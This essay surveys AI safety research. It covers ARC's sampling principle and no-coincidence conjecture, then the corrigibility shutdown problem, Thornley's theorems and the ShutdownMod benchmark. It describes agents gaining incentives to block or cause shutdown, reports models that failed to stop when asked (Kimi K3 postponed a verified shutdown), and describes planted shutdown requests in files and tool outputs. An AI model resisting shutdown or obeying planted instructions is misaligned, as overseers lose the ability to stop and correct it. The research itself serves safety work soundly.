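The condition is meant to rule out generalizing from examples without a reason. In ARC's example, 100 checked inputs all give 1, but the estimate stays near zero because G has no explanation for why the other inputs would also give 1. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of why to exist, and G may return 1 only after receiving it.

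ARC's 2026 account applies the ban to every object, including parts of the network. If two neurons are active together on 100 samples, G may not assume that they are correlated in general. G also may not derive a complicated new object from the network and estimate that object's average by sampling. Without this extension, a solver could hide a sampler inside a calculation that otherwise looks deductive.

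The same account allows random choices, which the earlier rule of thumb against random sampling seemed to forbid. In its example, each number from 1 to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and their scores add up to 40. A sampler divides by 1,000 and returns 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start by assuming that the scores behave like independent coin flips, which gives an initial estimate of zero. It then corrects this only for the numbers it has checked, so it returns 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the assumption is right, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, and the sampler's typical error is about 0.03. If the assumption is wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be terrible, and ARC hopes that some advice would then explain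 why.

ARC makes an exception for data about the world. For example, G may learn from samples how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because nobody can deduce this from a network's weights. ARC considers the exception justified because training has optimized the network to look good, and possibly to fool people, but nobody has optimized nature that way.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton says that few cases are still unclear to ARC, but that the idea isn't yet precise enough for anyone else to check. That may be enough for a small research group, but it would be a poor rule for a public prize, because entrants couldn't tell in advance whether their methods qualify.

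### A better sampler

One objection to the principle is that its baseline is the simplest kind of sampling. Importance sampling, for example, draws inputs from a distribution on which the rare event is more common, then reweights the results to correct for this. It can be far more accurate than plain sampling in the same time, so it could comfortably beat the error limit and meet every requirement except the one that rests on the undefined word.

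ARC replies that a mechanistic estimator should be able to beat every sampling method, because clever samplers do well by exploiting structure and a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. It also argues that this almost follows from the principle:

1. Take any sampler that is correct on average, and treat it as a new function. Its input is the string of random bits that the sampler uses, and its output is the sampler's estimate.
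2. The average of this function is the quantity that the sampler estimates, and its variance is the sampler's expected squared error.
3. Apply the principle to the new function with ε = 1. There should then be a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one run of the sampler and has no larger squared error.

ARC says "almost" because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, and the argument needs one that works across all of them.

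The reply shows how strong the conjecture is, but it doesn't help a judge who receives an importance sampler as an entry, because a requirement to match sampling can never exclude sampling. Requiring entries to beat the best known sampler by a stated factor would at least exclude known samplers. Wu and colleagues included a stronger baseline, quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It beat plain sampling by a factor of about 1 to 10, while their best algorithms beat plain sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers.

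Other results favour sampling. Wu and Hilton compared two importance samplers with two methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity, and both samplers did better on small language models. Hilton concedes that ARC has not shown the principle to hold for realistic language models. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, written by a contestant in ARC's contest on random networks, also reports better results from improving sampling than from refining an analytic estimate.

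Importance sampling fails in some cases, though. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, so an importance sampler has nothing to reweight. But treating the output as random immediately gives that hash a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

### Guessing zero for rare events

The error limit also allows a trivial solution in the cases that ARC cares about most. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p = 10⁻⁶ and the time limit allows N = 10,000 runs. Sampling has an expected squared error of about p/N, which is 10⁻¹⁰. Always answering zero has a squared error of p², which is 10⁻¹², so its error is 100 times smaller even though it ignores the network. It also involves no sampling, so it would count as mechanistic under the rule of thumb.

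Always estimating zero is more accurate than sampling N runs when the probability p is below about 1/N. The principle covers every tolerance, so for p = 10⁻⁶ the zero estimate fails once the limit allows more than a million runs. But for a catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁸, it doesn't fail until the limit allows 10¹⁸ runs, which is more than anyone can carry out.

Researchers studying low-probability estimation dealt with this by changing the score. The table compares four estimates of a true probability p = 10⁻⁶. For an estimate q, the ratio loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which Wu and Hilton used.

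| Estimate | Squared error | Error relative to the true probability | Ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹² | 100% | undefined |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 99% | 94.4 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 100% | 0.19 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 900% | 1.40 |

Squared error scores an estimate that is 100 times too low slightly better than one that is twice the true value. The ratio loss reverses this ranking. It also penalizes an estimate that is ten times too high much less than one that is 100 times too low, which makes sense when the event is a catastrophe.

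The ratio loss still allows constant answers, so a method had to beat Wu and Hilton's constant baseline to show that it had learned anything. The best constant under this loss is the average of the true probabilities. The simpler of their two extrapolation methods, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, barely beat the baseline.

Wu and colleagues instead measured error relative to the true probability, after sorting the probabilities into bands that each spanned a factor of ten. For any single probability, relative error ranks estimates in the same order as squared error. But it puts common and rare events on one scale, and a guess of zero always has an error of 100%, which makes it easy to see whether a method beats that guess. They changed the last layer of their random networks to output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With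 about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, where sampling would have an error of about 1,000%. It continued to beat every baseline down to about two in a hundred million.

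## A conjecture rewritten to exclude sampling

The matching sampling principle excludes sampling only through the undefined word "mechanistic". In an earlier problem, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) excluded sampling by asking about an event too rare to show up in any feasible sample. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025. Its confidence that neural networks have explanations is based partly on the conjecture. ARC discarded three simpler versions before it settled on the final one.

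### Gowers's principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians are often confident of statements that nobody has proved. For example, most mathematicians believed that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, though nobody had proved it when he wrote. He proposed the principle that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, someone should be able to explain why, and nobody has seen any sign of such an explanation.

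The reason doesn't have to be a proof. ARC gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, the fact that primes with remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes with remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good informal explanation, but when ARC wrote, the only proofs assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The principle also differs from induction, which sampling relies on. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, induction would lead us to expect the same proportion in later digits. Gowers's principle implies only that there is a reason for the 11%, which might apply only to the early digits.

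*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) explains that Gowers uses "coincidence" only for facts that are unexpected on broadly probabilistic grounds, and has a separate principle for "miracles", which are unexpected for other reasons. A formal version of the no-coincidence principle therefore needs probabilities. Each of ARC's drafts specifies a kind of object, a way to draw one at random, and a property that random objects should almost never have. The conjecture is that some fast verifier accepts every object with the property when given suitable advice, and rejects nearly all random objects whatever advice it is given.

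The words "whatever the advice" prevent the advice from stating the answer. If the string "this object has the property" could make the verifier accept, it would make the verifier accept random objects too. The matching sampling principle needed a random context instead, because its estimator uses its advice without checking it.

### Counting triangles

ARC started with graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. Each graph has three groups of n points, and edges join only points in different groups. Each possible edge is present with a probability of order 1/√n.

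Suppose the probability is exactly 1/√n and n is 10,000. The graph then has 300 million possible edges, of which about 3 million are present. It has about a million triangles on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. A graph with 100 million triangles would be nearly 50,000 standard deviations above the average. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, the chance of this would be about e^(−1.2 × 10⁹). There are only about e^(2.1 × 10⁸) possible graphs, so we should not expect even one of them to have that many triangles by luck.

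ARC's proposition is that for every ε > 0 there is a linear-time verifier, which receives a list of the edges and an advice string, such that:

- for every graph with at least on the order of n^(1.75+ε) triangles, if n is large enough, some advice of length linear in the number of edges makes the verifier accept;
- for a random graph, the probability that any advice makes the verifier accept tends to zero as n grows.

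With a polynomial time limit, the proposition would be trivial, because the verifier could ignore the advice, count the triangles, and accept if there were enough. The obvious way to count them is to check every pair of edges that meet at a point in one of the groups. At n = 10,000 this takes about 100 million steps, while reading the edges takes about 3 million. A linear time limit rules out this method for large n.

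The proposition turned out to be true, but ARC found the reason uninteresting. Its hint for the proof is to write the number of triangles as the trace of a product of matrices. In a proof along these lines, the verifier first checks how many edges there are and how they are spread over the points, and accepts if either is unusual. If both are normal, a large surplus of triangles forces a lopsided pattern between two of the groups. The points in those groups can then be given positive or negative weights so that edges join points with weights of the same sign far more often than they would by chance. The advice lists these weights. The verifier multiplies the weights at the two ends of each edge, adds up the products, and subtracts the total expected by chance to get a score. If the squared weights in each group add up to 1, a random graph with n = 10,000 almost never scores above about 20,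 whatever the weights. A graph with 100 million triangles scores at least about 99 for some choice of weights.

The same kind of advice therefore works for every graph with too many triangles, and the verifier never has to recognize different kinds of reasons. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, matrix quantities that are very hard to compute exactly. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough and moved on to circuits, which can express a much wider range of mathematical statements.

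### Circuits that always output 1

In the first draft of the circuit conjecture, a circuit takes n bits and outputs one bit, and the coincidence is that it outputs 1 on every input. The verifier must run in polynomial time, accept every circuit with this property when given suitable advice, and reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

If random circuits behaved like random functions, sampling would solve the problem easily. Without using any advice, the verifier could run the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accept if every output was 1. It would accept every circuit that always outputs 1, and it would accept a random function only one time in 128, which is less than 1%.

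But random circuits don't behave like random functions. In a layered circuit, two inputs that produce the same values on every wire of one layer also agree in every later layer. Differences between inputs therefore tend to disappear, and ARC notes that most sufficiently deep circuits of this kind output 0 on every input or 1 on every input. A circuit that always outputs 1 is then unsurprising. The draft is also false for such circuits, because if 40% of them always output 1, the verifier has to accept that 40% and can't reject 99%. So whether the draft is trivial or impossible depends on how one draws the circuits.

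### Circuits that never output all zeros

The next draft gives the circuit 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence is that it never outputs all zeros. At n = 10 there are 1,048,576 inputs and 1,024 possible outputs, so a random function would output all zeros for about 1,024 inputs.

This rules out simple sampling when n is large. To reject a random circuit, a sampler has to find an input that gives all zeros. That takes about 1,000 runs at n = 10, but about 10³⁰ at n = 100.

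The draft still fails for deep random circuits. These tend to give the same output on every input, so they never output all zeros unless that one output happens to be all zeros. Most deep circuits would therefore have the supposedly outrageous property.

### Reversible circuits

ARC solved this problem by using reversible circuits, in which every gate has as many outputs as inputs and never gives the same output for two different inputs. Different inputs therefore stay different through every layer. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) reports that Gay and colleagues have proved that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent.

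A reversible circuit produces every possible output exactly once, so it can't avoid all zeros. ARC therefore looks only at the ends of the strings. Call a reversible circuit on 3n bits zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier, which receives a reversible circuit on 3n bits and an advice string, such that:

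- for every zero-avoiding circuit, some advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

ARC suggests a way to draw the random circuits, though it doesn't think the choice matters much as long as the circuits are deep. Each circuit has n² layers of n gates. Each layer assigns the 3n wires to gates at random, three to each, and each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

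To estimate how rare zero-avoiding circuits are, treat the circuit as a random permutation:

1. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n free bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs.
2. Each one gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ.
3. If these events are roughly independent, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ), which is about e^(−2ⁿ).

At n = 10 there are 1,048,576 such inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

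A tiny chance doesn't make something an outrageous coincidence if there are enough opportunities for it to happen. ARC gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each come true 1% of the time. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should come true by luck, and none of those ten needs a reason. The same test for ARC's random circuits gives different results at n = 10 and n = 20:

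| | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random circuit is zero-avoiding by luck | 10^−445 | 10^−455,391 |
| Number of possible circuits | 10^6,414 | 10^56,033 |
| Circuits expected to be zero-avoiding by luck | 10^5,969 | none |

At n = 10, a huge number of circuits should be zero-avoiding for no reason. This doesn't undermine the conjecture, because it concerns large n, and the verifier can check every input when n is below some fixed size. By n = 20, no circuit should be zero-avoiding by luck, so any zero-avoiding circuit should have a reason for being so.

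One such circuit flips every bit, so it turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones. The true share of zero-avoiding circuits is therefore much larger than e^(−2ⁿ) for large n.

Even at n = 10, a circuit can be far more likely to be zero-avoiding because of simple structure than by luck. Suppose that one of the last ten wires only enters gates that always keep or always flip its value, and that an odd number of them flip it. If that wire starts at 0, it ends at 1, so the circuit is zero-avoiding. One gate in 35 always keeps or always flips a given wire's value. Over 100 layers, the chance that at least one of the ten wires meets both conditions is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, which is more than 10²⁹⁰ times the chance of being zero-avoiding by luck. ARC also sampled small zero-avoiding circuits at random and reports that the reason they were zero-avoiding was immediately obvious from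 looking at them.

### Why 99% and not 100%

Requiring 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC believes to be false. NP = coNP would mean, for example, that every circuit that never outputs 1 has a short proof of this that anyone can check quickly.

ARC shows the connection by turning any circuit D, with n input bits and one output bit, into a reversible circuit. The new circuit takes three n-bit blocks x, y and z, leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only if D(x) = 1, so the new circuit is zero-avoiding exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" where this argument gives "unsatisfiable".) A verifier that was always right about reversible circuits would therefore give a short proof of this for every D that never outputs 1.

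Because the verifier only has to be right about 99% of random circuits, it can accept some circuits for a reason that doesn't show they are zero-avoiding, provided those circuits are rare. Take a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. When the input ends in n zeros, only n of the scrambled bits are free, so there are 2ⁿ cases, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The probability that such a circuit is zero-avoiding is therefore about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has to accept the 37% of these circuits that are zero-avoiding, and it may have no way to distinguish them from the other 63%. It can accept all of them simply because their first n bits are untouched, since hardly any random circuits leave those bits alone. A verifier that had to be right about every circuit would need to separate the two groups.

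The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. ARC suspects the conjecture would also hold for all but an exponentially small share of random circuits, and says it chose 99% to avoid working out how the resources the verifier needs depend on its error rate.

The wording is also ambiguous about which random circuits the 99% refers to. Read literally, it refers to all of them. If 2% of random circuits were zero-avoiding, the verifier would have to accept them, and the conjecture would be false even if the verifier never made a mistake. A weaker reading counts only random circuits that are not zero-avoiding. Hilton replied that the two readings are equivalent if the share of zero-avoiding circuits tends to zero, which ARC thinks is very likely. If the share didn't tend to zero, being zero-avoiding would not be an outrageous coincidence.

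### Raising the percentage

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a response to ARC's post, shows how the weaker reading could imply a version with any percentage below 100%. Suppose a verifier V wrongly accepts up to 1% of the circuits that are not zero-avoiding. The problem of recognizing these mistakes is in NP, because each one can be proved with the advice that made V accept and an input showing that the circuit is not zero-avoiding. Standard theory then gives a fast way to translate any circuit C into another circuit C′ that is not zero-avoiding exactly when C is one of V's mistakes.

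A stricter verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and C′. If C is zero-avoiding, it is not a mistake, so C′ is zero-avoiding too, and V accepts both given suitable advice. If C is a mistake, C′ is not zero-avoiding either, so V may still reject C′.

This helps only if V rejects some fixed share of the translated mistakes, which the argument has to assume. If V rejects half of them each time, 14 rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to less than one in a million. But if each translation squares the size of the circuit, 14 rounds also multiply the exponent in the running time by 16,384. The running time is still polynomial, but it is too long for any computer.

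The post's author finds the assumption quite reasonable but is inclined to think the conjecture is false. Hilton replied that the stronger version seems plausible when the verifier's running time grows this fast, but he didn't see why the assumption should be true. Another ARC researcher pointed out that if the running time grew much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1 over the error rate, a polynomial-time verifier could avoid mistakes altogether, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. The conjecture would then again be equivalent to NP = coNP.

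### Loopholes in variants of the conjecture

Small changes to the final statement can make it trivial or impossible. A commenter noticed that it becomes trivial if it covers only circuits made of Toffoli gates, which are standard reversible gates that flip one bit if two others are both 1. These circuits never change an input of all zeros, so they are never zero-avoiding, and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. ARC's suggested distribution avoids this by allowing all 40,320 gates.

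ARC cares more about neural networks than reversible circuits, but random networks can have the same problem as ordinary random circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson studied very wide networks with random weights, scaled so that signals stay the same size from layer to layer. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two inputs with a correlation of 0 reach about 0.32 after one ReLU step, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation approaches 1 as depth increases, so a deep network gives almost the same output for every input.

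They proved, using a standard approximation for wide networks, that outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. Tanh qualifies, and so does ReLU with about 0.4 subtracted. With the shifted ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer, 0.36 after two, and eventually to zero.

Dunbar and Aaronson then proposed a version of the conjecture for tanh networks, without taking a position on whether it is true. In this version, the coincidence is that no input of n entries, each 1 or −1, gives an output of n negative numbers. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of such inputs is one. A network that behaves like a random function would therefore have the property about 37% of the time. No verifier can accept 37% of random networks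 while rejecting 99%, so the conjecture as printed seems to be false for a reason unrelated to explanations. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* describes the question with 2n input bits instead, which lowers the chance to about e^(−2ⁿ).

Another commenter suggested using the property ARC most wants to explain, a trained language model's low average error in predicting text. This would make sampling work again, because almost any small random sample of text would distinguish a good model from 99% of random ones. The commenter's version requires a deterministic verifier, so a good model could in theory do badly on exactly the texts the verifier tries. This requirement seems a weak defence against sampling, since only an unusual model would do that.

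### Do reasons always exist?

Some critics reject the principle behind the conjecture. One commenter cited computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what many simple systems will do is to run them. On this view, most true statements about such systems have no explanation shorter than checking them. The commenter also cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some provable statements have only astronomically long proofs in a given formal system. Other mathematical patterns hold for a very long time before they break, and the commenter argued that it would itself be an enormous coincidence if these two phenomena never occurred together.

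ARC replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. The commenter answered that any system of heuristic arguments would have its own Gödel statements, and gave the example of a randomly chosen cellular automaton (a simple grid-based program) that takes 15,000 bits to describe and hasn't stopped after 15,000 steps. ARC's counting rule excludes such cases because it applies only to events so unlikely that nobody would expect even one among all the candidates. Many such programs should run that long, so there is nothing to explain.

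The speed-up theorem also seems to be a weaker objection to the conjecture than to Gowers's general principle. Someone could build a circuit that is zero-avoiding only because some statement with an astronomically long proof is true. But the circuit would probably need a recognizable component, such as a proof checker. The verifier could accept the circuit on that basis, without deciding whether the statement is true, as long as few random circuits contain anything similar.

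Cryptography raises a different worry, because a circuit can have a surprising property for a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC, used to think that its attempt to combine logic with statistical reasoning made no sense. He wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* after a conversation with Aaronson convinced him that the attempt points to interesting questions. He still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of "everything happens for a reason" to fail because of cryptography or Gödel's theorems.

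The conjecture partly avoids this problem because it requires only that good advice exist, however hard it is to find. Suppose someone takes a zero-avoiding circuit with a simple explanation and obfuscates it. The advice can contain the original circuit, its explanation and the random bits used in the obfuscation. The verifier can then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same circuit. Obfuscation would still be a serious obstacle to finding the explanation from the obfuscated circuit alone.

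This reply doesn't cover circuits that are zero-avoiding for what Aaronson calls a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason" that nobody designed. He suspects that this may be the usual case. He likes the question anyway, because either answer would reveal something about how far researchers can hope to understand neural networks from their weights.

### Hard to prove and hard to refute

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. Refuting it would prove that P does not equal NP, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time verifier could decide directly whether a circuit was zero-avoiding, and the conjecture would be true.

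A refutation also couldn't consist of a list of circuits with a single proof that they are all zero-avoiding, because, as a commenter pointed out, that proof could serve as the advice for each circuit with small changes. ARC agreed, but noted that someone might still show that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some enormous circuit is zero-avoiding by pure luck. ARC considers it more realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works, even if nobody can prove that it does.

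The conjecture could also be true or false for an uninformative reason, and ARC considers it more likely to be true for such a reason than false for one. For example, it would be true if NP equalled coNP, but the advice might then reveal nothing about why a circuit is zero-avoiding. A clever verifier based on sampling could also satisfy it, in which case ARC says it would want to revise the statement again. If the conjecture were false for a reason that bears on explanations, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

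## Excluding systems that do nothing or say what people expect

Each of the two conditions in ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is trivial to meet alone. A verifier can accept every zero-avoiding circuit by accepting all circuits, and it can avoid mistakenly accepting random circuits by rejecting all of them. To meet both conditions, it must distinguish between circuits.

A system that does nothing meets many safety conditions. A robot that never moves breaks nothing, and a chatbot that refuses every request gives no dangerous advice. Agents that do nothing can even score points on some benchmarks. Safety problems therefore also need a usefulness condition that such systems fail.

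### The shutdown problem

The best-known pairing of this kind comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They consider an agent that has a shutdown button and maximizes a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. The problem is to write a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent has a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
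2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary task.

Several simple agents meet some of the conditions:

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
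| Presses its own button at once | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Values all outcomes equally | no | yes | yes | unclear | no |
| Cares only about its task | no | no | usually | no | yes |

The first row assumes that shutting down only means stopping. But an agent running heavy machinery on a building site may have to bring the machinery to a safe halt, which an agent that never acts can't do. The third agent has no reason to build or avoid building disobedient agents, so it may or may not satisfy condition 4.

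A weak usefulness condition still admits some agents that do nothing. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count a shutdown problem as solved if the expected benefit to humans is at least zero. If a switched-off agent provides exactly zero benefit, an agent that always shuts down immediately solves the problem.

Other agents are safe only because they are weak. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it. Thornley therefore restricts the problem to agents powerful enough to interfere. Soares and colleagues similarly word their conditions in terms of incentives, because they don't want an agent that looks for ways to resist and fails to find any. They compare adding penalties for particular kinds of resistance to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster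 that burns bread.

### Setting the value of shutdown

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent then has a reason to prevent the press if the reward is too small, and to cause it if the reward is too large.

Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90% by giving up one point of task value. If shutting down is worth nothing, leaving the button alone gives an expected 5 points and lowering the chance to 10% gives 8.1, so the agent interferes. It leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 points. If the agent gives up only 0.01 points by interfering, the range shrinks to between about 9.98 and 10.00. A capable agent can probably interfere while giving up very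 little, and its expectations about the task change as it works, so a fixed value for shutdown won't stay in the range for long.

Stuart Armstrong suggested adjusting the number automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a bonus equal to the task value it would have expected without the press, minus the value it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected value is then always the same whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that under their version of this scheme, the agent won't give up any task value just to change the chance of a press.

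But the agent also won't put any effort into keeping the button working. If it is writing control software for machinery, and making the software obey shutdown commands takes a minute longer, it won't do so, because the bonus makes up for whatever it loses by being unable to shut down properly. The scheme therefore fails condition 4.

It also gives the agent a strange reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value given no press is then 10, and the bonus makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

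Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five utilities in order of priority: deference to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and being useful. Each has enough weight that the later ones can't override it. In the simplest version, the agent can disable the switch and act, wait for a human decision, or turn itself off. The first utility gives +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative, which excludes both an agent that resists and one that shuts itself down.

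Nayebi proved that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a broad class of environments, but that the ranked utilities can. Much of the second result comes from rewarding the agent directly for waiting. Nayebi accepts that the hard part remains, which is to train a system whose learned utilities really represent "deference" or "truth". Nayebi also proved that an agent can meet the safety conditions and still do more harm than good on average, so usefulness needs its own condition.

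### How usefulness conflicts with shutdown

Thornley asks for agents that are both "shutdownable" and "useful", and warns that if nobody can build such agents, developers may choose ones that are useful but not shutdownable. Thornley's three theorems show how the two requirements conflict.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and doesn't object to tampering with the button as such.

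The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with four, it must prefer a long life with five to the short life. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

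The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid being shut down. For example, a reasonably patient agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it will be shut down tomorrow unless it spends today preventing that, it will give up today's 50 facts.

The second theorem does not apply to an agent with no preferences, and the third does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next moment. Neither agent would be much use, so an engineer who avoids a theorem in one of these ways has to give up some usefulness.

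Thornley's later proposal drops one of the theorems' assumptions, completeness, which makes every lack of preference an exact tie that any small improvement breaks. People's preferences don't always work like this. Someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be unable to choose after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that

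- have preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length;
- have no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

Having no preference here means choosing at random. An agent that chose everything at random would meet the second condition, so the first is needed to make the agent useful.

### A usefulness score that ignores length

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this kind of agent performs worse. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. A neutrality score is highest when the agent is equally likely to live for each possible length of time. A usefulness score compares the coins the agent collects with the most that any agent could expect to collect in a life of that length.

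Suppose a short life offers at most one coin and a long life offers 1,000:

| Agent | Average coins | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects nothing, either length equally likely | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always delays shutdown, collects every coin | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Either length equally likely, collects every coin it can | 500.5 | 1 | 1 |

The pair of scores excludes the inert agent and the one that always delays shutdown. But the third agent gets perfect scores while earning about half as many coins as the second, and the loss grows without limit as the long life offers more coins. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Some of the loss is intended, since an agent that always chooses 1,000 coins over one delays its own shutdown when the reward is high enough. But reporting average coins as well would show how many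 coins the agent loses by being neutral.

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems show catastrophic AI systems would be hard to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes may also not want to ignore it. Thornley had argued against relying on a trained aversion to tampering with the shutdown button, because the aversion might cover only the kinds of tampering used in training, or might be outweighed when the stakes are high enough. Thorstad replies that developers need this specific aversion only if the agent is already willing to cause a catastrophe after a clear warning.

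The disagreement is about what training will produce, and the theorems can't settle that. Thorstad also leaves out the requirement that agents not cause their own shutdown, since causing it might be the right thing to do before a catastrophe. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further by defending building agents whose goal is to be shut down. They argue that such agents need not manipulate people into pressing the button. Without condition 3, only the usefulness requirement excludes an agent that switches itself off immediately.

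### Testing with genuine and planted requests

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent at work and tests whether the agent stops. A model that stopped at any hint of a shutdown request, whoever wrote it, would pass every one of these cases, so the test also hides shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent reads during its task. The agent should ignore these, because anyone might have written them.

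The table compares four of the seven models with two imaginary programs. The first column of results is for requests sent as plain text, with no way to check who sent them.

| System | Failed to stop when asked | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always stops | 0% | 32 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
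| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Program that never stops | 100% | 0 of 32 |

Gemini may be quicker than Fable 5 to stop for anyone, judging by the second column, which could explain why it looks far safer in the first. There were only 32 planted requests per model, all with the same wording.

Biyani and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for checking whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. Fable 5's failures to stop fell from 23.0% to zero and Qwen's from 47.5% to 11.7%, but DeepSeek's rose slightly, to 8.5%, so some of the refusals in the first test were reasonable caution. Some agents carried on even after confirming the signature. Kimi K3 once postponed a verified shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

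### Measures of low impact

Another way to make an agent safer is to penalize it for changing the world. An agent that does nothing avoids the penalty, so the designer subtracts the penalty from a reward for the task. Suppose delivering a parcel is worth 10 points and unavoidably causes two units of change. With a penalty of one point per unit, delivery scores 8 and the agent delivers. With a penalty of six points per unit, delivery scores −2 and the agent does better by doing nothing.

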